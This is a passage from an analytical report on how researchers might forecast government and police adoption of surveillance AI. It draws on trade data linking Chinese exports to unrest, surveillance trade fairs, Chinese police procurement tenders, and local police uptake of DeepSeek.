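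The effects of these characteristics are hard to separate. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with the lower income per head must have more people, so "poor", "populous" and "large labour force" may describe much the same countries. Testing this many variables across about a hundred countries will also produce some strong results by chance. Military budgets, which stood out in the Carnegie index, were weaker predictors here. Countries with large budgets in dollars were 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China, while those that spent a large share of GDP on defence were 6 percentage points less likely.

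### Unrest and purchases in the same year

Wealth and regime type change slowly, so they can help predict who will buy, but they are little help in predicting when. Unrest is the most interesting predictor because it varies from year to year.

The economists measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Their broad definition includes protests and fights as well as threats, demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval, for a total of 18.4 million events. They tested whether a country was more likely to make at least one surveillance AI deal with China in years when it had more unrest than usual. Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, and the regression also accounts for worldwide changes from year to year.

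The table shows how the chance of a deal changes when unrest rises by one standard deviation, with standard errors in brackets. A value of 0.097 means a rise of 9.7 percentage points. The figures come from the version of each test with the most controls, and the baseline is the year before the unrest.

| Deals | Two years before unrest | Same year | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
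| Autocracies and weak democracies buying from China | −0.020 (0.022) | 0.097 (0.048) | −0.016 (0.013) | 0.024 (0.016) |
| Autocracies and weak democracies buying from the US | 0.053 (0.083) | 0.236 (0.139) | −0.132 (0.086) | 0.074 (0.072) |
| Mature democracies buying from China | 0.027 (0.042) | −0.071 (0.053) | 0.009 (0.026) | −0.026 (0.035) |

The increase in Chinese deals in the year of the unrest ranges from 0.073 (standard error 0.041) with the fewest controls to 0.097 (0.048) with the most, so it is borderline statistically significant. There is no detectable change in deals two years before the unrest or in the two years after it.

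The increase is also of modest use for forecasting. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 recorded deals with Chinese firms in fourteen years, so at most about one year in six contained a deal. An increase of ten percentage points would bring that to roughly one in four, so most years of unrest would still have no recorded deal. Some of the deals would also be repeat orders by countries that already had the technology.

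The April 2025 abstract describes these purchases as "following domestic unrest", which goes further than the estimates do. An earlier abstract by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the more accurate phrase "in years of domestic unrest". The data are yearly, so they don't show whether a contract signed in March came before or after protests in the same year. They can show that unrest and purchases tend to occur in the same year. Unrest may well come some months before purchases, but the data cannot show this.

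The economists argue that unrest probably causes the purchases, because purchases don't rise beforehand. This evidence makes a slow build-up over several years unlikely, but it doesn't show the order of events within the year. For example, a government might buy cameras ahead of an election that then brings people onto the streets.

They also conclude that governments facing unrest turn to China in particular, because deals with American firms did not clearly rise. The evidence for this is thin, since the American estimate is more than twice the Chinese one, if the two tables use the same scale, and is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. The evidence is firmer for the contrast with mature democracies and for a parallel with weapons. Imports of Chinese arms also rose in years of unrest, while Chinese investment and construction did not. This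 pattern suggests that governments were buying tools of control, including AI.

### What finer dates could add

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same economists, has better dates and covers China itself. It matches police contracts for facial recognition, taken from a Finance Ministry database of about three million government contracts, with unrest in each prefecture (the level of government below the province) by quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, rose clearly in the following quarter and then faded. Within China, then, unrest came up to about three months before the rise in purchases.

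The effect was modest here as well. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was about 18 more events in a quarter, in prefectures that averaged 2.4. It went with an extra 0.2 standard deviations of police purchases, or roughly 0.7 of a contract on an average of 1.7. To test whether the unrest caused the purchases, the economists looked at unrest predicted from local weather, which affects whether people gather. This gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24.

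Three months is probably close to the minimum. A Chinese police force buys from a Chinese supplier through a familiar procedure, while a foreign government may first have to arrange a loan and negotiate.

Monthly dates for international deals would show whether unrest or the purchase comes first, and by how much. GDELT already dates each event, so only the deal dates are missing. Press releases usually have a date, but a company may announce a contract months after signing it, and a case study may appear only once the system is running. There would also be few deals to study. On the averages above, Chinese firms made about 114 deals with autocracies and weak democracies, which is less than one a month across 52 countries. Researchers would have to pool the deals and line them up by how many months after a burst of unrest each one came. Even a rough answer would help forecasters judge whether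 protests give a year's warning of a purchase or none.

### Police contracts in China as a sign of exports

Beraja and colleagues also found a signal among sellers. They compared Chinese AI firms whose first government contract came from the police or another security body with firms whose first contract came from a non-security public body, such as a bank, hospital or school. All the contracts were in prefectures with recent unrest. The firms with security contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting afterwards, with standard errors just under 2 points.

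The economists' explanation is that police contracts give a firm data as well as money. A contractor can train its software on surveillance video and other government records, then use what it has learned in products for other customers. Two years after such a contract, firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half.

A police contract is a very weak warning sign that a firm will export. Only about 1% of the firms that won these contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. (The estimated increase is larger than 1%, apparently because the regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries.) The contract also doesn't indicate which country will buy. It could still shorten a watch list, since only 1,095 of the 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms in the study had won at least one security contract, and those are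 the firms whose foreign activities are most worth following.

### Weak points in the trade data

The trade study depends on deals that somebody chose to publicise, so if American firms are more discreet than Chinese ones, China's exports will look more biased towards autocracies than they are. Beraja and colleagues reply that companies do announce sales to repressive governments, and they reproduce press releases about a Chinese sale to Saudi Arabia and an American sale to Kuwait. These don't show how many such deals stay hidden. They also repeated the comparisons between China and the rest of the world without the United States and got similar results, but the bias could remain if Israeli or European firms are as discreet as American ones.

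News coverage could also distort the unrest result. Journalists write more about a country in a year of unrest and are more likely to mention its new cameras, so more deals would appear in the data even if the government bought no more than usual.

The economists know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was US$22.5 million for Chinese contracts and US$21.5 million for non-Chinese ones. Each of the remaining 95% counts as one deal, whether it is a small pilot or a national network.

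The samples are much smaller for questions about long-term effects. Among autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI in restless periods, 1 of 21 (5%) became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 (22%) among those that imported less. If just one of those five transitions had happened in the first group instead, the rates would be 10% and 17%. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual almost one time in five. The economists acknowledge that the sample is small. They also say that a government's move towards tighter control may have caused both the purchases and the decline in the quality of elections, so they don't attribute the decline to the cameras.

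Two appendix tables, one covering only deals up to 2017 and the other only deals from Carnegie's sources, have estimates for China that are all identical to the third decimal place. One set is probably a copying error. In both tables, the lean towards autocracies is 17 points with a standard error of 10, so the headline figure of 22 is better read as a rough estimate.

### Supply, demand and capacity

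Researchers' main explanations for the spread of surveillance AI emphasize what exporters offer (supply), what governments want (demand), or what a country can afford and operate (capacity).

The newest figures relevant to countries' capacity to adopt AI cover its use in general, not by police. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates from Microsoft's usage data that 15% of the world's working-age population uses AI. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead with 59% each, 18 of the top 30 economies are European, and the rate is below 13% in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. Data from a single company may miss people who use other products, but AI use is clearly linked to wealth. If police forces adopt AI along with office workers in their countries, rich states, including rich autocracies, should adopt it first. Chinese surveillance deals went disproportionately to poorer countries,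 so language models could spread among police forces in a quite different pattern from cameras.

Police may not adopt AI at the same time as the general population, however. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of which parts of a state adopt AI first, looks for signs of AI assistance in documents that governments publish. It proposes repeating the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules fixed in advance. Such a series would supply the dates that the trade data lack. But the study's samples include Chinese policy commentary, briefings from China's science ministry and news from the White House science office, and a ministry's use of AI to draft briefings reveals little about whether police use it. The study also warns that publishing such results could encourage countermeasures and lead to false accusations.

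The argument that supply helps explain who buys rests on China's lead as an exporter. Allowing for size and distance, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to have sold a country surveillance AI, relative to other advanced goods. Its firms had subsidies and police customers at home, and IBM, Microsoft and Google, three of the 23 US companies in the data, restricted such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. The economists doubt that these restrictions explain much, because American sales leaned towards mature democracies even before 2018. They could not test whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies.

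Demand better explains why purchases cluster in years of unrest. It also fits with governments buying from suppliers in more than one country. Feldstein notes that Pakistan, which buys Chinese safe city cameras, paid the Canadian firm Sandvine US$18.5 million for a system to monitor internet traffic. Governments may have good reason to want these tools. In the study of Chinese prefectures, weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* questions whether prediction software can serve autocrats so well, but governments that believe it works may still buy it.

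Researchers still disagree about how far regime type shapes demand. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan tested the common claim that autocracies import AI from China and democracies from the United States. They found that China and the United States each sell to both kinds of government, and that China sells to more countries. Their model, which uses data from Stanford, Carnegie and the World Bank, links regime type to American exports but not to Chinese ones.

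This seems almost the reverse of what Beraja and colleagues found, but the gap narrows for deals up to 2017. For that period, they estimate that American sales lean 23 points towards mature democracies, while China's lean towards autocracies falls below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about recent years and about how much confidence to place in a range as wide as 2 to 42 points. Both studies give forecasters reason to count democracies among China's likely customers.

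Feldstein combines the accounts, arguing that countries with a mix of democratic and autocratic features acquire these tools because domestic demand meets cheap Chinese exports. That seems about right for cameras, which someone has to make, finance and install. An open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and run) needs no exporter, so subsidies, loans and a vendor's record with the Chinese police should matter less. Unrest would still matter, and so would having someone who can make the software work, though the intelligence service in Mali, one of the world's poorer countries, needed only one consultant for this.

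## Trade fairs and police exhibitions

Companies hire stands at trade fairs to show their equipment to police and interior ministries, and some of what happens there becomes public. This sometimes shows that a particular police force is interested in a particular product, whereas data on wealth, politics and unrest can only narrow a list of likely buyers.

A researcher can record which companies exhibited, what they claimed about their products, which delegations attended and what orders they signed. Organisers often publish exhibitor lists months ahead, but these cover only the sellers. A signed order is much firmer evidence, but by then the purchase has already been made.

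### Open halls and closed rooms

Reporters can walk round the big police exhibitions in Doha, Beijing and the Chinese port of Lianyungang and talk to the salespeople. ISS World, a series of shows for companies that sell interception equipment and spyware, is much harder to observe. The rules for its European show in June 2027 limit invitations to phone companies, government employees, police and vendors. Six of the training tracks admit only sworn officers and military, intelligence or government staff, who have to show official photo ID. The organisers also turn away anyone from Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba, and anyone under US sanctions, so an Iranian agency could be absent from the show and still be shopping for spyware.

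The organisers publish the sponsors' names and sales pitches. ISS World's list for the June 2027 show was online at least six months ahead, with NSO Group as lead sponsor. NSO's entry mentions preventing terrorism and crime but not Pegasus. Some smaller firms describe their products more fully. Conntour offers software that searches video using plain-language descriptions, such as a person doing graffiti, and runs entirely on the customer's premises. BlackScore and Octostar sell AI tools for investigators that work on networks cut off from the internet. Other sponsors advertise how many customers they have without naming them. Datafusion claims more than 35 governments, and the Italian firm IPS says agencies use its monitoring platforms in around 20 countries.

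The guest lists are normally secret, but Privacy International's *New surveillance industry database reveals small-town US police departments browsing surveillance tech* describes who attended six ISS World shows in Washington, Dubai and Prague between 2006 and 2009. Intelligence agencies came from Kenya, Yemen, Bahrain, Libya and Egypt, and interior ministries from Pakistan, Sudan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia. The shows also drew the US Fish and Wildlife Service and 47 American police departments, some with fewer than five employees.

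Egypt later used commercial spyware against the opposition politician Ayman Nour, but the tiny American departments presumably bought none. A ticket to ISS World Europe costs at most $1,295, so sending an officer commits an agency to very little. The officer may not be there to buy, either. The 2024 programme included a seminar, open only to police and government staff, on 20 free tools for investigating cybercrime.

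The six guest lists also came out too late to serve as a warning. Privacy International published them after the Arab uprisings of 2011, more than a year after the last show.

### Omega's exhibitor records

The Omega Research Foundation, which monitors the trade in military, security and policing equipment, works with the Campaign Against Arms Trade to publish data on exhibitors. Each entry gives the company, its country, the fair and the date, and can also list the stand number and products. Omega uses the data to follow companies, spot new products that police could abuse and find gaps in the law.

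Omega knows of about 1,750 fairs and has complete exhibitor lists for around 200 of them. It warns that the data are not generally suitable for comparisons, and the gaps are largest in some of the countries most relevant to this report. Omega has 8,495 exhibitor entries for the British government's Security and Policing show and 3,616 for Milipol Qatar. It has none for CIPATE and CIEPE, two Beijing police fairs that China's Ministry of Public Security helps to organise and that have run for 11 and 15 editions. It also has none for Interpolitex in Moscow, which the Russian interior ministry helps to organise. Iran's police fair has 43 entries after 16 editions. A zero almost certainly means that nobody has collected the lists, so a chart of exhibitors by country would mostly show where Omega had found lists.

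The data are better suited to following one company from fair to fair. A researcher can see when a vendor first exhibits in a new region, sometimes before the fair takes place, since Omega already lists exhibitors for a defence fair in Germany in March 2027.

*Surveillance Technology at the Fair*, a 2021 Atlantic Council study, compared Omega's 107,542 exhibitors with 777 organisations that had sponsored ISS World shows or spoken at them between 2003 and 2020, and found 224 names on both lists. It rated 59 of these firms highly likely to be marketing interception or hacking tools at arms fairs, and another 22 somewhat likely. Almost three-quarters of those 81 had exhibited outside their home continent, and five foreign firms had exhibited in Russia or China.

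The researchers did not collect sales data and treated an exhibit as a sign that a firm was willing to sell in that region. They think they missed many Chinese vendors, because they matched names only in English and few Chinese companies attend ISS World. This is a serious gap in studying surveillance AI, since China is its leading exporter.

Privacy International (2016) tried to make it possible to compare the marketing and sales of surveillance technology by publishing more than 1,500 brochures, data on over 520 companies and more than 600 reported exports. A researcher with dates for both the brochures and the exports could test whether a product's brochure tends to come out before its first export. But the collection is now ten years old and predates most of the AI products on show today.

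### Three exhibitions in 2026

CIPATE, the Beijing police and anti-terrorism fair, ran for three days in early June and aimed to attract police from China and abroad. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a camera from the Chinese company Tiandy that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once, who have to stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy recommends the camera for the waiting areas outside interrogation rooms, where four of them could cover two dozen people, and says the results are more than 90% accurate. That figure means little unless we know how far off a blood pressure reading can be and still count as accurate. Other vendors showed analysis software that uses language models. Indonesia expressed interest in buying Chinese equipment, especially counterterrorism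 gear.

The Public Security Tech Expo in Lianyungang, from 7 to 11 September, was larger and more international. The organisers had invited more than 100 companies and filled over 13,000 square metres, according to *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles* (Wang and Liang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times. The forum alongside it drew more than 2,100 delegates from 139 countries, regions and international organisations, according to *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026).

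*China's police state goes global at surveillance conference* (Kua, 2024) reported that the agency AFP found dozens of Chinese firms at the Lianyungang event in 2024. The exhibition has probably grown since then, though "dozens" is too vague to show by how much. The number of exhibitors is a poor guide to how much surveillance AI is on offer, since the products in 2026 included a single-seat aircraft, a grenade-shaped device that stuns people with light and noise, and a forked pole for catching suspects by the arms or legs.

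Milipol Qatar, held in Doha from 20 to 22 October, had about 280 exhibitors from 33 countries, according to Euronews' *Drones and AI on display as Milipol Qatar draws global security firms* (2026). That was more exhibitors than at the previous edition (Varghese, *Milipol Qatar 2026 attracts more exhibitors despite regional challenges*, 2026). Orders signed at the 2026 fair were worth $220m, according to TradeArabia's *Milipol Qatar 2026 closes on high note; nets $220m deals* (2026).

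The orders are real purchases, so they are better evidence than salespeople's claims. But the $220 million total covers all kinds of security equipment, so it doesn't show how much, if any, was spent on AI. It equals about ten surveillance AI contracts of the median size that Beraja and colleagues found. Qatar's interior ministry is also one of the fair's organisers. If it is a major customer too, it may hold back contracts it has already negotiated and sign them publicly at the fair, in which case the signings would give no advance warning.

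### Products already in use

Much of what companies exhibit is already on sale, and police already have some of it. Nexwise, a Chinese company, showed a robot dog in Lianyungang that can fire a net at a person holding a knife. Nexwise says the dog can respond on its own to more than 200 situations. Tay reported that the company had sold such machines to 30 Chinese cities in nine provinces, roughly one in ten of the country's prefecture-level cities. The dog had also been used at China's National Games in November 2025, ten months before the expo.

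Nexwise exports the dog "and other tech solutions" to more than 20 countries in Europe, the Americas, South-east Asia and the Middle East, but it is unclear how many of them bought the dog. The foreign customers may not be police forces. The only prospective buyers Tay mentioned were private security firms in Malaysia. Foreign buyers of the single-seat aircraft use it, without its police equipment, for tourism and sport.

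In *China's security state sells an AI dream*, Wang reported for The New York Times on a Beijing conference in autumn 2025 where technology executives spoke to police officers from all over China. One chief executive suggested that software could help police to understand a person's state of mind from medical history, online shopping, dealings with neighbours and the use of smart appliances. Another company promoted door locks that could detect unauthorised people entering a rented home. A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security said that patrol robots could learn to look for protest banners. Procurement records can help to show which of these claims describe real products.

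Wang could not tell how many of these systems worked and how many the companies were exaggerating to win contracts. Public procurement documents provided part of the answer for one company, SDIC Intelligence. The year before, it had won a $2 million contract to help Dongguan, a city in southern China, build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contacts, and a $200,000 contract from a county government for a platform that analyses where people go and when.

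For SDIC, at least, the sale came before the exhibit, though the records don't prove that it was promoting the same software in the ballroom. In September 2024, the year of the Dongguan contract, Kua had seen SDIC in Lianyungang demonstrating software that sharpens blurred faces, a different product from the phone profiles. The Beijing conference was also a late sign of SDIC's work for the police. About seven years earlier, in 2018, according to the US Treasury, the authorities in Xinjiang were making residents install an app that SDIC had developed under its former name, Meiya Pico.

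Vendors can also reveal existing customers on stage. An executive from iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, said the company was working "in limited ways" with police in ethnic minority areas and that its software could recognise 202 Chinese dialects. The executive described the work as a way to protect minority languages. Human rights groups have long accused iFlytek of helping the state monitor minorities by their voices. Such remarks are useful evidence that a vendor works with police, but they come after the work has begun.

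Chinese vendors may be especially likely to exhibit products they have already sold, because they have a large home market. Chinese spending on IT for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily figures that Tay cites. A company can sell to dozens of Chinese cities before it looks for foreign police customers. A product's first sale in China might therefore give more warning of a foreign government's purchase than its first appearance at an international fair.

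### How long from exhibit to purchase?

To measure how much warning an exhibit gives, a researcher needs the date a company first showed a product and the date a foreign police force first bought it. The records of these fairs do not include both dates for any product, so the table lists the five that come closest.

| Product | Dated exhibit | Known sales | Why the interval can't be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
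| Nexwise robot dog | Lianyungang, September 2026 | 30 Chinese cities, with exports claimed to more than 20 countries | No foreign police buyer or date |
| Huawei's "Public Safety Solution" | Lianyungang, September 2024 | Claimed use in more than 100 countries and regions | Foreign sales came before this exhibit |
| Caltta's emergency response platform | Lianyungang, September 2024 | Project in Mozambique | Foreign sale came before this exhibit |
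| Tiandy's vital-signs camera | Beijing, June 2026 | Demonstration only | Too recent |
| Cellebrite's phone extraction tools | Fairs in China and Russia from 2013 | Customers in both countries | No date for the first purchases |

The products may have been exhibited earlier, so even a dated purchase would give only a minimum time between first exhibition and sale. Huawei's figure of more than 100 countries and regions comes from the company itself. Feldstein's 2019 index documented Huawei surveillance AI in at least 50 countries. Later growth or deals that Feldstein missed may explain some of the gap, but Huawei's package may also include systems without AI.

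A better study could choose 50 AI products when they first appear in exhibitor lists, before anyone knows which will sell, and then search for contracts over the next five years. Choosing products that have already sold abroad would be easier, but it would leave out the products nobody bought and make fairs look like a better signal than they are. Omega's lists would help date each product's first appearance. Contract dates would have to come from award notices, leaks or company announcements, and in the most secretive states they might never become public.

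### What a delegation can predict

The Lianyungang figures allow a rough estimate of how much, at most, attendance could help predict adoption. If 130 of the 139 countries, regions and international organisations were countries, about two-thirds of the world's 195 or so countries attended. If a fifth of all countries, or 39, adopt a given tool in the next two years, and all of them sent delegates, still only 30% of attending countries (39 of 130) would adopt it.

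If every adopter attended, attendance would have perfect recall as a signal of adoption, but its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.7, because 91 of the 156 non-adopters attended too. Absence would be more informative, since none of the 65 countries that stayed away would be adopters. In practice, adopters sometimes stay away, perhaps because they buy from Israeli or European companies. That would lower the likelihood ratio further, and absence would no longer rule out adoption.

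Delegates' actions and statements can help narrow down which countries may adopt new police technology. At the 2024 Lianyungang event, Sydney Gabela, a major general in the South African police, told AFP that the delegation was looking for new technologies to deploy at home. An Ecuadorian colonel wanted to establish links and begin training with the Chinese police. In Beijing two years later, Indonesia was interested in buying equipment, though mostly for counterterrorism. Such statements identify a country and sometimes a type of product, so researchers can record them as forecasts and check them later. Enough time has passed to compare Gabela's statement with South African police contracts.

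Fairs are worth watching mainly because their sponsor and exhibitor lists are free, often appear before the event and cover companies that sell all over the world. The fairs also show which kinds of tool are about to reach the market. The language-model software in Beijing and the plain-language video search at ISS World suggest that police in many countries can expect to be offered such tools, though nobody can say which forces will buy them.

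Trade fairs can be an unreliable guide because almost everyone goes and companies have good reason to exaggerate. But a product that works badly may still sell as a deterrent, a point that Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, made to The New York Times about Chinese surveillance. A sceptical reporter who correctly judges that a product doesn't work may therefore be wrong to conclude that no police force will buy it.

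Adoption that doesn't involve a vendor can also go unseen at fairs. Police who want a finished product with training and support may well meet a company like Octostar at ISS World, but an agency that has its own system built around an open-weight model, as Mali's did, has no need to attend.

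## Tenders, plans and other documents from the buyers

Vendors decide what visitors see at a fair, but plans, budgets and tenders come from the police, who have to justify their spending to a higher office, tell bidders what they want and sign for what arrives. Where a state publishes these documents, outsiders can learn months ahead which force wants which tool and how much it expects to pay. China publishes many of them, and the researchers who have searched them for AI have mostly studied China.

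### From plan to maintenance contract

The earliest document is usually a policy. According to *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security* (Mei, 2026), the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on "intelligentization", its word for bringing AI into internal security work, to manage threats to its rule. A national policy gives little idea of who will buy what, but sometimes an order names a place. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes how a central Party commission gave Shanghai the job of building software to handle criminal cases in 2017. Shanghai launched the result, the 206 System, in 2019, so anyone who knew of the order had about two years' warning. The system combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and can assess how dangerous a suspect is.

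Annual plans are more specific. In July 2026 the police in Minhang, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to complete a task in steps by calling on other software. The tender, *Collaborative Support System for Police AI Agents* (2026), cites a 2025 notice in which the city police set out IT projects for 2026 and told district forces to build agents for their own work. The notice came out at least six months before the tender. It would have been a good lead for a researcher who read it in 2025, but one who first hears of it from the tender gets no advance warning.

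A tender gives the budget, the functions the buyer wants and a timetable. The police in Xuchang (2026), a city in central China, wanted equipment that searches large volumes of video quickly, including a portable version for a single officer. The budget was 2.6 million yuan (roughly US$370,000), and the winner had to install everything within 90 days of the contract taking effect. A published contract is a later step towards installation. Under the Shanghai police's *Electronic Police Equipment* contract (2026), a company had to finish new traffic cameras at 164 sites within 85 days of signing.

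The award is easier to miss than the tender. In Minhang the bidding agent has two working days to announce the winner, and the formal notice period lasts one working day. The police and the winner then have 30 days to sign the contract. The police pay at most 30% after signing and the rest out of the next year's budget, so that budget, if detailed enough, could show whether the project continued.

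Acceptance is the buyer's formal check that the system works. The Shanghai government procurement site's *Integrated Economic Investigation Application* (2026) describes this process for a project on economic crime. Outside specialists test the software, its security and its encryption. The city's data bureau then organises a final inspection, which also covers how much officers use the system. If Shanghai published the result, it would be one of the few official documents on routine use.

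Buyers can keep publishing documents about a system for years after they buy it. In July 2026 the Shanghai police looked for a company to maintain their "smart criminal investigation" system, whose equipment and software were no longer under free warranty, according to the tender *Smart Criminal Investigation Application System* (2026). Warranties in the other Shanghai documents run from one to five years, so the system had probably been in place for at least a year. A maintenance notice is good evidence that the police thought a system worth keeping, though it comes too late to serve as a warning. Researchers could use such notices to check which old tenders led to systems that stayed in use.

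| Document | Example | Time until the system should be working |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the centre | 206 System, 2017 | About two years |
| Annual plan | City police notice of 2025, leading to the Minhang agents | More than a year |
| Tender for software | Minhang agents, 17 July 2026 | Nine to ten months |
| Tender for equipment | Xuchang video search, bids due 24 August 2026 | About four months |
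| Signed contract | Shanghai traffic cameras, 2026 | At most 85 days |
| Maintenance tender | Shanghai criminal investigation system, July 2026 | None, because it is already installed |

Except for the 206 System, these dates are deadlines the police set, or estimates from them, and projects can run late. Hong Kong's police got facial recognition more than ten months after their target date.

### What the police ask for

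The largest public collection of Chinese surveillance tenders comes from ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analyses some 76,000 notices that central and local governments published between 2004 and May 2020. The notices are often very detailed. In July 2019, for example, a township office in Guangdong explained where it would put new facial recognition cameras, based on where it expected residents to go in the course of a day. But ChinaFile found that the authorities had only partly coordinated their millions of cameras, and that it was uncertain how well the equipment worked.

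The New York Times used many of these records in a 2022 investigation of predictive policing, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *An Invisible Cage*. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of procurement documents, as well as police research papers and vendors' patents and presentations. More than 100 of the procurement documents described surveillance of "key persons", a category that could include petitioners, drug users, people with mental illness and suspected political agitators. Police in rural Zhouning County bought 439 cameras in 2018 and listed the coordinates of each one. Nine were to go outside the homes of people with mental illness. In 2020 police in Nanning bought software that could alert them when more than three key persons checked into the same hotel or nearby ones. Some buyers also wanted a "red list" of people the system must ignore. One Guangdong document reserved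 this list for government officials.

Tenders are particularly good evidence of purpose, because a buyer who hides the purpose from bidders may get the wrong product. They are weaker evidence that the product contains AI. In 2022 police in Tianjin bought software from Hikvision that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing to complain. According to the procurement document, the data would be used to train machine-learning models in the future, so at the time of purchase the scores may have come from fixed rules. For instance, the police wanted the software to raise a person's risk level if that person had low social status or had suffered a tragedy.

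Ryan and colleagues at ASPI used a wider range of sources, including procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements, media reports and police posts on social media. They also tested how Chinese models respond to 200 politically sensitive images, but those tests concern censorship rather than police purchases. Their most detailed policing case is the "City Brain" of Pudong, another Shanghai district. The system combines data from cameras and sensors, and one of its components came from a 2023 tender by the town of Zhangjiang that Baidu eventually won. The town wanted software that could analyse footage from 2,300 video sources, spot illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. According to the tender, the project would overturn the old way of enforcing the law, but the researchers could not tell from Chinese sources what this meant in practice.

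The researchers acknowledge that such material is weak evidence. Local governments and vendors both gain from looking advanced, and the researchers did not try to check each claim in detail. They argue that even gross exaggeration is informative because it shows what officials would like to have. This makes sense for a tender, which describes something the buyer doesn't yet own, but a police force's account of its own success needs more support.

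In 2026 the Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents, interviewed people in the industry, and found a newer wave of purchases. Local authorities in China are adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The push followed a directive that Beijing issued in 2024 after a series of violent attacks. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* calls it the most significant attempt in years to modernise the network. The documents can show that such upgrades exist, but a dozen or so are too few to show how common they are in a country with thousands of local governments.

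### Reading thousands of notices

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out from a larger collection. A language model then translated each one and extracted the main facts, and the researchers read a large share themselves, checking the translations against the original Chinese.

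The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include virtual reality, data management and robotics, so the 9,000 is a count of requests that could support AI rather than of AI systems. They chose not to count requests by task or technique, because many were vague or covered several at once. That was probably wise, but it means the study can't be used to tell whether demand for facial recognition, for example, is rising.

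Most of the requests had small budgets and timetables of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues took as a sign that they were for experiments and prototypes. If police forces buy AI in the same way, a tender would give less than six months' notice of a new system, and sometimes that system would only be a trial.

The military is mostly outside internal security, but a few of its requests overlapped with it. One was for visitor terminals that could exchange data in real time with the police's mobile network. Another was for a tool to scan thousands of people's social media posts for signs of gambling or the use of software that gets round internet controls. The researchers could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians.

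The same method would work on police notices. It would be more useful for forecasting if researchers also returned to each request a year later and looked for an award, a contract, an acceptance report or a maintenance notice. None of these studies did this systematically, so there is no measured precision for Chinese police tenders, and the 75% in the invented example at the start of this report is still an assumption.

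### How DeepSeek reached the police

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments were using DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Early uses were mostly services for residents and companies. Guiyang added the model to its complaints hotline and emergency dispatch, and Beijing offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to help them register and fill in forms.

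Police forces were just as quick. Besides the force in Chengdu, which connected the model in February, Ryan and colleagues found that many local police bureaus announced something similar in 2025. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, one of China's poorer provinces, said in a February WeChat post that their platform used DeepSeek with video feeds and sensor data and could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Hangzhou announced the same month that R1 was helping its City Brain process data. In 2020 a police newspaper had described officers arresting a fugitive in Hangzhou within 17 minutes of a match by the police version of City Brain.

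The forces that announced DeepSeek in February probably put it on machines they already owned or had an existing contractor do it, since an ordinary tender is unlikely to have been quick enough. In Minhang, bids were opened three weeks after the notice, and signing could take up to 30 days after the award. On that timetable, a force that published a tender the day R1 was released might not have had a contract until March. Thome saw a shortage of computing power as a limit on wider use, and a force that outgrows its machines may later have to buy more, but that tender would come after the model was installed.

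The announcements were public, yet even specialists missed them. On 28 March Thome wrote that there was no evidence so far of DeepSeek being used for surveillance, repression or military purposes, but the Weiyuan post had already been online for at least four weeks. Only people reading county police accounts would have seen it, and a regular automated search of those accounts would have removed most of the delay.

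By the autumn there were documents from buyers, though mostly military ones. Cheung and Lau, whose October study of DeepSeek appeared in the same journal as Thome's article, took their tender evidence from a procurement site run by the armed forces. They found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek, and private firms had won most of the contracts. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would come to between three and four and a half million over six months. If "dozens" means about 50, DeepSeek appeared in fewer than one notice in 60,000. That figure is a poor measure of DeepSeek's importance to the military, which buys many things unrelated to software, but it does show how easily a manual search could miss such requests.

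Reuters saw the study before publication but could not verify all of the tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Its own search of procurement notices and patents found demand for Huawei's AI chips among bodies linked to the military, which supports the broader view that the military is turning to Chinese technology.

Cheung and Lau drew on academic journals and a book, not tenders, to judge that most police uses were pilots or drafting aids. Their study did not document a wave of police purchases, though readers who remember it for its tenders could easily think it did.

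### Xiamen's list of wishes

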